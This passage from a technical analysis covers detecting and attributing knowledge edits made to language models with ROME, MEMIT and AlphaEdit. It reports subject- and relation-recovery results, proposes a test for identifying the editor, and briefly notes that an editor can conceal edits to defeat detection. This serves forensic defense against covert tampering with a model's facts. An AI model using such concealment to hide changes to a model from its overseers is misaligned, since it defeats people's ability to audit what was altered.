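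Editing more facts should make edited subjects harder to separate from unedited ones, because a larger span contains more of every key. In Llama-3-8B, a random input direction would score about 0.08 against the span of 100 keys and 0.26 against the span of 1,000. Real keys resemble each other, so unedited candidates probably score higher. The rank stops growing at 4,096 facts, so beyond that the recovered span can't contain all the edited keys.

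Sun and colleagues also prove that the method identifies exactly the right subjects if the candidate list contains them all, the keys and the residuals are independent, and every edited subject's key lies closer to the span than any unedited candidate's by some minimum angle. The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the measured recall is better evidence that the method works.

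### Why AlphaEdit's subjects can be harder to find from outputs

Without access to the weights, recall on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was lower for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT. With 100 CounterFact facts, it was 0.45 for AlphaEdit and 0.68 for MEMIT. With 10 facts, it was 0.76 for AlphaEdit and 0.96 for MEMIT. On GPT-J, recall was almost the same for both editors. Sun and colleagues write that the gray-box method falls to between 0.43 and 0.55 at 100 facts, but that range fits only AlphaEdit's results on the Llama and Qwen models.

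The gap between the editors also depends on the sentence. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with four other sentences, including "The detailed address of … is" and "We know that … is". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact, the gap was 23 points for the original sentence and between 6 and 16 points for the others. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit's subjects were slightly easier to find than MEMIT's with three of the five sentences. Recall from the weights stayed at 0.93 or higher throughout.

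A low gray-box recall doesn't mean an editor disturbs the model less. The method finds a subject when predictions for it change more than predictions for other subjects. It can fail because an edited subject changes little in an unrelated sentence, or because many unedited subjects change as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit altered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's predictions on unrelated prompts more than MEMIT did, which supports the second explanation. Side effects of the edit may therefore make the edited subjects hard to pick out. This evidence is indirect because the comparison used batches of 2,000 facts.

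### From the subject to the edited relation

A subject alone doesn't tell the examiner which fact about it changed. Sun and colleagues recover the relation from the models' outputs, using the entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one. Since editors push the new answer's probability close to 1, the edited prompt should show an unusually large drop. For each recovered subject, they try 1,000 candidate prompts and compute

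score = (entropy before − entropy after) / entropy after

A drop from 4 to 0.1 scores 39, and a drop from 4 to 2 scores only 1. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) With 100 facts, the right prompt came first, or among the first 20, in these shares of cases:

| Model | Dataset | MEMIT, first | MEMIT, first 20 | AlphaEdit, first | AlphaEdit, first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
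| GPT-J | CounterFact | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| | zsRE | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| | zsRE | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CounterFact | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| | zsRE | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

Prompts used in AlphaEdit edits were somewhat harder to recover on the Llama and Qwen models, but the dataset affected recovery more than the editor did. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower results on zsRE to the more complex wording of its questions.

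Access to the original model mainly improves the first guess. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact, using only the edited model and choosing the prompt with the lowest entropy was right in 35 percent of cases, while the full score was right in 51 percent. Within the first 20 guesses, the difference was two percentage points.

Some errors occur because the edit also affects related prompts. For example, one edit changed where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, but the correct prompt ranked only 17th, behind prompts about where the band was headquartered and where it was developed. The edit had evidently made the model more certain about several kinds of location.

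Once the examiner has a subject and a prompt, they can get the old answer by querying the original model. After 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the top-ranked prompt led to the old answer for 32 to 35 percent of the facts, depending on the model. At least one of the top 20 prompts did so for 74 to 81 percent.

### A test for naming the editor

Sun and colleagues assume that the examiner knows which editor produced the change. The assumption matters, because applying AlphaEdit's rule to a ROME or MEMIT edit means leaving out C, which put the wrong subject first in the toy case. An examiner who doesn't know the editor could begin by measuring how much of ΔW lies inside P's range:

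share = ‖ΔW·P‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

For AlphaEdit, the share is 1 because ΔW = ΔW·P. For ROME, it depends on the key. Let kᵢ be the key's component along the i-th eigenvector of C, σᵢ the corresponding eigenvalue and τ the threshold. Then

```
          sum of (kᵢ/σᵢ)² over directions with σᵢ ≤ τ
share  =  ───────────────────────────────────────────
          sum of (kᵢ/σᵢ)² over all directions
```

This share is below 1 whenever the key has a component in a direction that P removes, and it is 0.8 in the toy case. A single MEMIT edit has the same share as a ROME edit at the same layer because the two updates differ only in scale. The share for a batch of MEMIT edits is generally below 1 too.

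The difference from 1 can be very small, however, because ROME usually writes little in the directions that P removes. With a threshold of 0.01, the four cases used earlier to compare the editors' sizes give

| C (diagonal) | k | ROME's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.005 | (3, 2, 1) | 0.9999 |
| 100, 1, 0.005 | (3, 2, 0.1) | 0.990 |
| 100, 0.005, 10⁻⁸ | (3, 1, 0.001) | about 1 − 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.011, 0.009 | (10, 1) | 0.015 |

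On Llama-3-8B, even a change spread evenly over all input directions would have a share above 0.99, since P removes so few of them. The examiner would have to distinguish a zero remainder from a tiny one, and rounding makes that difficult. Suppose an edit changes a matrix by 1 percent of its norm, rounding to bfloat16 adds an error of 0.15 percent, and P removes 40 directions. AlphaEdit's remainder would then be about 0.00006, close to the 0.0001 in ROME's first case.

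A more informative test would look at how ΔW is distributed over the eigenvectors of C. The squared length of ΔW·uᵢ measures how much an edit writes in direction uᵢ. For a single fact, it is proportional to (kᵢ/σᵢ)² with ROME. With AlphaEdit, it is proportional to kᵢ² up to the threshold and zero above it. If C is an average over ordinary text, σᵢ is the average of kᵢ², so a typical key has kᵢ² close to σᵢ. ROME's edit then falls off as 1/σᵢ, while AlphaEdit's grows with σᵢ until it stops at the threshold. For four directions, this gives

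| Eigenvalue of C | Part of ROME's edit | Part of AlphaEdit's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.009 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.011 | 0.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0 |

Both editors place more than 99 percent of the edit inside P's range, so that percentage alone would barely distinguish them. But ROME writes almost entirely in the direction that ordinary text uses least, while AlphaEdit writes almost entirely in directions just below the cut-off. Subject names may not have typical keys, so a single edit would follow this pattern only roughly.

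The share also depends on how the examiner computes P. If the examiner uses the same C but a higher threshold than the editor did, P keeps all of the editor's directions and AlphaEdit's share stays at 1. With a lower threshold, the share falls below 1. A different text sample changes the eigenvectors, which could lower the share and blur the cut-off. Looking at the whole distribution reduces the threshold problem, because the examiner can search for the point where the edit stops instead of assuming a threshold. The examiner can also reproduce the default projector from the public AlphaEdit code.

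A share of exactly 1 would identify a null-space projection, but not necessarily AlphaEdit. Fang and colleagues also added their projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, and the resulting editors could produce the same share. The distribution might also help here, because a finished MEMIT update multiplied by P would still fall off as 1/σᵢ below the cut-off. A share below 1 doesn't rule out AlphaEdit, because trimming the update afterwards with RECT generally moves it out of the null space. Neither test can reliably separate EMMET from MEMIT, because their row spaces are normally the same.

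None of the studies discussed here reports this share for real edits. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) addresses a related problem by training classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones, using a model's hidden states and output probabilities. The classifiers detected edits reliably in tests with two models, two datasets and four editors, even when the training and test data came from different models and datasets. But they classify one fact at a time and don't identify the editor. The study leaves to later work both detecting whether a model contains any edits and detecting edits from an editor the classifier hasn't seen. To run the test proposed here, researchers could write the same facts with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit and compare the three distributions.

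### What can prevent attribution

The subject method needs a candidate list that includes the edited subjects. It always returns N names, even if the list contains none of them, so an examiner should also check whether the highest scores are close to 1 and clearly above the rest. Sun and colleagues call this reliance on a candidate list a limitation and suggest that later methods may work without one.

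The tests covered ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not EMMET, RECT or PRUNE. Judging from the algebra, the MEMIT rule should also work for EMMET, and for MEMIT with PRUNE applied once at the end, since both leave the row space unchanged. RECT is harder to predict because the rank of its update no longer indicates the number of subjects, and its strongest components lie only approximately in the original span.

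Sun and colleagues also found that the person making an edit can greatly lower recovery by concealing the edit, although strong concealment damages the model's general abilities.

Finally, their tests compare a model just before and just after editing. If someone fine-tunes the edited model or merges it with another one, the difference from the original includes those changes as well. This could be a particular problem for ROME and MEMIT, because multiplying by C amplifies changes in the directions that ordinary text uses most. Take C with diagonal entries 100, 1 and 0.005 and the key (3, 2, 1), and suppose later training adds 0.01 to the first entry of a row:

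```
                         row of ΔW                row used for scoring
ROME, edit only          (0.0001, 0.01, 0.98)     (0.015, 0.01, 0.005)
ROME, later change       (0.0101, 0.01, 0.98)     (1.015, 0.01, 0.005)
AlphaEdit, edit only     (0, 0, 0.5)              (0, 0, 0.5)
AlphaEdit, later change  (0.01, 0, 0.5)           (0.01, 0, 0.5)
```

ROME's scoring row was a multiple of the edited key, but after the small change it points almost entirely along the first direction, which ordinary keys share. AlphaEdit's row hardly changes because its rule doesn't multiply by C. In this example, AlphaEdit protects old knowledge more strictly and also leaves a more durable trace of its subject. Testing this on real models would require fine-tuning them after each kind of edit and rerunning the subject method.
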